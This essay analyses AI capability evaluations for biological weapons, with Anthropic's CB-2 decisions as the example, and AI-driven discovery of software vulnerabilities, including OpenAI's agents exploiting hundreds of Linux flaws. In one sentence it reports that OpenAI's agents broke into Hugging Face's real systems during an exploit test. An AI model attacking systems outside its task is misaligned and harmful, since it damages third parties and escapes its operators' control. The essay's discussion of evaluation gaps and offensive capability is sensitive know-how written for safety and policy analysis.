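| PhD-level experts writing reports on novel biological work with the model | No report worried every expert | Some reports worried some experts |

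The model beat people on all three tests that examiners could score against an answer. The evidence that it fell short came from open-ended work, where experts had to judge quality. Anthropic called the first test a weak signal because nobody knows what score would indicate a dangerous ability to invent weapons. A high score on harmless problems might reflect general skill in biological design, or only familiarity with that kind of problem.

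Anthropic also asked specialists to spend two days discussing ideas with Opus 4.6. They generally found that it sped up and broadened their research but didn't consistently produce insights beyond the published literature. It was also poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. These findings are quite close to the sceptic's picture of a system that recombines existing ideas, and Anthropic reasonably counted them as evidence against CB-2.

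The poor average quality of a model's ideas is weaker evidence about danger in general, because a team with good judgement of its own could ask for 1,000 ideas, discard 999 and use the one good one. The current CB-2 wording gives little weight to such help, since the team would supply the scarce expertise itself.

Rare successes are also hard to detect in a small study. Suppose ten specialists each spend a session with a model and none gets a dangerous new idea. If sessions are independent, there would still be about a 6% chance of that result (0.75^10) even if the true rate were one session in four. Testing for a rate of one in 1,000 would take thousands of sessions, and there may be only a few hundred people qualified to run them.

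Even a striking idea would be hard to classify. Specialists would have to check that it wasn't already in the literature, as people do when they trace disputed discoveries, but secret weapons programmes don't publish their work. They would also have to judge, without testing the idea, whether it would work. The reports that worried only some of Anthropic's experts suggest that such judgements vary.

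Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably falls short of CB-2, but thought the case for this relied too heavily on a few people's opinions. By their reading, fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also found no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which involves designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had two hours with its tools and one million tokens, which cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's price. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. Giving the model a larger budget and publishing how its score changed would be a fairly cheap way to settle this.

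gentic.news argues that weak measurements create a bias towards concluding that a model has not crossed a threshold. That is true if a company waits for positive proof, since proof of invention is so hard to get. Anthropic avoided the problem with CB-1 by acting once it couldn't rule the capability out. The same rule would be more costly for CB-2, because the uses it would restrict overlap with ordinary biological research. Extending protections without declaring the threshold crossed, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5, is a compromise between the two.

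The reviewers complained mainly that nobody independent had checked the CB-2 decision. Anthropic had given outside groups a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for other risks, such as those from autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no such examination for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers wanted an outside assessor to see the unpublished data behind the decision and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio had recently done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

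## New software vulnerabilities from known methods

Researchers need only a spare computer to test whether a model has found a new way to break into a program, but they can't safely test whether it has invented a biological weapon. Software security therefore offers much better evidence on whether AI can create hazards that nobody has recorded. By late 2026, AI could clearly create such hazards without needing a new concept.

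### New flaws of familiar kinds

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets somebody make a program do something it should prevent, such as handing over private data. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of the flaw. If the program's developers don't know about the flaw yet, security researchers call it a *zero-day*, because the developers have had no days to fix it.

A newly found flaw is usually a new instance of a kind of error that programmers have known about for decades. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives an example from its browser, in which a table with more than 65,535 rows made a stored number overflow, like a car's odometer passing its highest reading. Overflows are a textbook error and this one was found by known methods, but it had gone unnoticed for years. Even fuzzers, which are programs that bombard software with odd inputs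 to see what breaks, had missed it.

Many of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, according to Anthropic. The oldest had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. People knew about these kinds of error all along, but there is far more code than anyone has time to read carefully. The Linux kernel alone has over 40 million lines. A system that could only apply recorded methods would still find new flaws there by using those methods on code where nobody had tried them.

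### Checking a flaw by running the program

Running a supposed exploit on a test machine takes minutes, harms nobody and shows whether the exploit works. If it gives an ordinary user full control of the machine, for example, it has succeeded.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how OpenAI used AI agents to find and exploit flaws in the Linux kernel in October 2026. Agents picked out the 7% of the kernel that mattered most for security and reported 2,308 possible flaws in it within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724 within 30 hours. Agents then wrote exploits for 948 separate flaws, each giving an ordinary user full control. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown.

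The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $2,060 for each previously unknown flaw. Hacking contests have paid people $20,000 to $70,000 for one exploit of this type.

Even this verifier can accept an exploit that uses the wrong flaw. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but 20 of those exploits used a different unknown flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then added a separate check that each exploit used the right flaw. Those 20 were errors for someone trying to repair a particular flaw, but they would have been just as useful to an attacker.

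The Linux run also complicates the claim that models use only known methods. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers found ten techniques that neither they nor outside specialists had seen before. OpenAI is keeping the details private for safety, so others can't judge whether these are minor variations or new combinations. The hazard doesn't depend on new techniques, however, because an old one is just as dangerous when it works on a flaw nobody has fixed.

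### How fast the reports are growing

In its August 2026 note on the pace of discovery, METR found the sharpest acceleration in software vulnerabilities. The table covers four of METR's data series. cURL is a widely used tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is an encryption library. The growth column shows what growth will be if reports keep arriving at the same rate for the rest of the year.

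| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 to date | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | About 8 times | 15 (42%) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | About 11 times | 18 (46%), and perhaps 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | About 2.8 times | 37 (11%) |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | About 2.5 times | 26 (1.3%) |

The last column doesn't reliably show how much AI contributed. The cURL figure may be too high, since 14 of the 15 credits list somebody who works for an AI security company but not how they found the flaw. The Firefox figure is probably much too low. *Hardening Firefox With Mythos* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Mozilla's Bobby Holley as saying that a single release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. One published entry can cover several flaws, which may explain part of the difference.

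Reviewers rated 12 of the 15 AI-marked cURL flaws in 2026 as low in severity, compared with 10 of the other 21, which gives some support to the expectation that AI finds mostly trivial flaws. But the low-severity share of all cURL flaws fell from seven of nine in 2025 to 22 of 36 in 2026, so the average flaw seems to have become more serious. The number rated above low rose from two to 14, and only three of those 14 were AI-marked. Across its sources, METR found that the more severe categories also grew, though generally more slowly.

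The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has risen much less than the number published. METR cites figures from the security company VulnCheck, which counted 10% more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while all published vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Attackers often start to use a flaw months or years after its publication, so the difference may shrink. The figures also count flaws rather than attacks, and a single flaw can let attackers into thousands of organizations.

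### Money, verification or reasoning

People may simply be spending more on finding vulnerabilities. METR mentions that Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of Mythos Preview credits for finding and fixing them, and suggests that fear of AI may also have led companies to spend more on traditional methods. That would help explain why so few of Microsoft's entries mention AI. But the same spending would have found far fewer vulnerabilities a year earlier. Mozilla's developers, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, recall that until recently open-source projects knew AI bug reports mostly as "unwanted slop", which took seconds to generate and a long time to refute.

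Easy verification helps explain why those reports improved, since agents can now test a suspected flaw before reporting it. It can't be the whole explanation, because fuzzers had been running programs automatically for years. Several of METR's other series, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, are also easy to verify but show no clear acceleration. One possible reason is that a speed record changes only when someone beats the best result so far, whereas every new flaw adds to the count, however ordinary it is. Old software also had many flaws that were easy to find, which correspond to low apples in the apple-picking model.

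The best evidence for better reasoning is a comparison between two models. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, with the same supporting software, GPT-5.6 Sol produced exploits for 166 Linux flaws and GPT-6 Cyber for 948, and notes that the figures all come from OpenAI. A difference that large is probably due to the model, unless OpenAI also spent much more on the second run. *How Anthropic’s Mythos has rewritten Firefox’s approach to cybersecurity* reports that Mozilla's developers credit both more capable models and better techniques for using them.

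These explanations probably depend on one another. Better models made the search worth paying for, and cheap tests let companies run it on a huge scale. Which mattered more still affects forecasts. If spending was the main cause, companies should find fewer new flaws once they have searched the most important programs thoroughly. If better reasoning was the main cause, each stronger model may find flaws that earlier ones missed in the same code.

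### Long attacks with known techniques

Finding a flaw is different from carrying out an attack. An attacker who wants a company's files may have to get into one computer, steal a password, move to other machines and copy the data without being noticed. Every step may use a documented technique, and some attacks need no new flaw because the victim hasn't installed old updates. The attacker most needs the ability to keep a long plan on track and recover from mistakes.

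The UK AI Security Institute tests this on network ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent must complete a long series of steps. In its 2026 tests, newer models generally got further than older ones. This is progress in persistence and reliability, and it would be dangerous even in a model that never found a zero-day. However, range results overstate the threat to a company whose security staff would notice the intruder and respond.

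Results on other tests were also mixed. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed all 11 attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular at least once, compared with eight for GPT-6 Astra. On another test, FrontierCyber, it solved 90 of 288 challenges, slightly fewer than Astra's 96, and none of the 15 hardest. It also failed against every target that had all its defences in place.

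OpenAI's agents have already attacked a real target, though. They broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits.

### The Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety policy reflects the difference between finding flaws and conducting attacks. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of the following:

- find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help
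- devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

A model can meet the cybersecurity threshold through zero-days alone, even if they are all familiar kinds of error. It needs a novel strategy only if it qualifies through whole attacks. The equivalent biological threshold depends much more on novelty.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it, the first of its models to do so. In summary, OpenAI said that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which is essentially the zero-day route.

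Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which can't have come from a published answer. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of a well-defended operating system.

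The designation is still OpenAI's own judgement, and words such as "many" and "hardened" give the company wide discretion. The failures on FrontierCyber show that some defences still work, though OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same Critical rating in November.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders can use the same models, and some think this will leave software safer than before. Developers who tried Mythos Preview, quoted by LWN (2026), had found no category of flaw that people could discover but the model couldn't. They argue that flaws only people could find gave attackers an advantage, because an attacker could spend months looking for one flaw while a defender had to find them all. In their view, that advantage shrinks if machines make every flaw easy to find.

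There is some evidence that defenders are ahead. OpenAI's agents wrote a patch for every flaw they exploited in Linux, and 61 of the flaws had a fix in the official code by the end of the ten-day project. The slow growth in exploited flaws is also consistent with defenders being ahead, but it is weak evidence because the data are delayed.

The argument works best for software like Firefox, which has a well-funded team and updates itself on most people's computers. Many other devices get updates late or never. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, and OpenAI expects that even less capable models may be able to write exploits once a flaw is public. It warns that people should assume a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on a system without the latest patches has full control of it.

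OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited period before advanced offensive tools become widely available. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells such tools to defenders, but the view is plausible. If the window closes before people have patched most important systems, the same discoveries will help attackers more.

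### What carries over to biology

The software case shows that a system limited to known methods can create a new hazard. Someone who thinks AI's biological risks are remote because models "only recombine" therefore needs a further argument about biology.

There are good arguments of that kind, and the strongest concerns testing. OpenAI's agents checked 2,308 suspected flaws in 30 hours. If each check instead took a week of laboratory work and a laboratory could run ten at once (both figures are invented), the same number would take over four years, and a model couldn't improve its guesses quickly. The checks would also need materials, equipment and skilled staff, and when a biology experiment fails, it is often unclear which step went wrong.

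AI also gives novices less help with laboratory work than with finding software flaws. METR quotes Anthropic's account of engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a working exploit. They needed no manual skill, because the model could do the whole job on a computer. The novices in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models had to do the work by hand, and nearly all of them failed.

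Slow testing is less reassuring for known biological weapons, because much of it is already done. It would also be less reassuring for novel ones if simulations became accurate enough to replace many experiments, or if models could run automated laboratories. Defence is also slower in biology. Developers can fix a browser and send users the update within days, but a vaccine has to go through development, trials and manufacture before millions of people can get it. A new biological hazard would probably be much harder to find and fix than a new software flaw.
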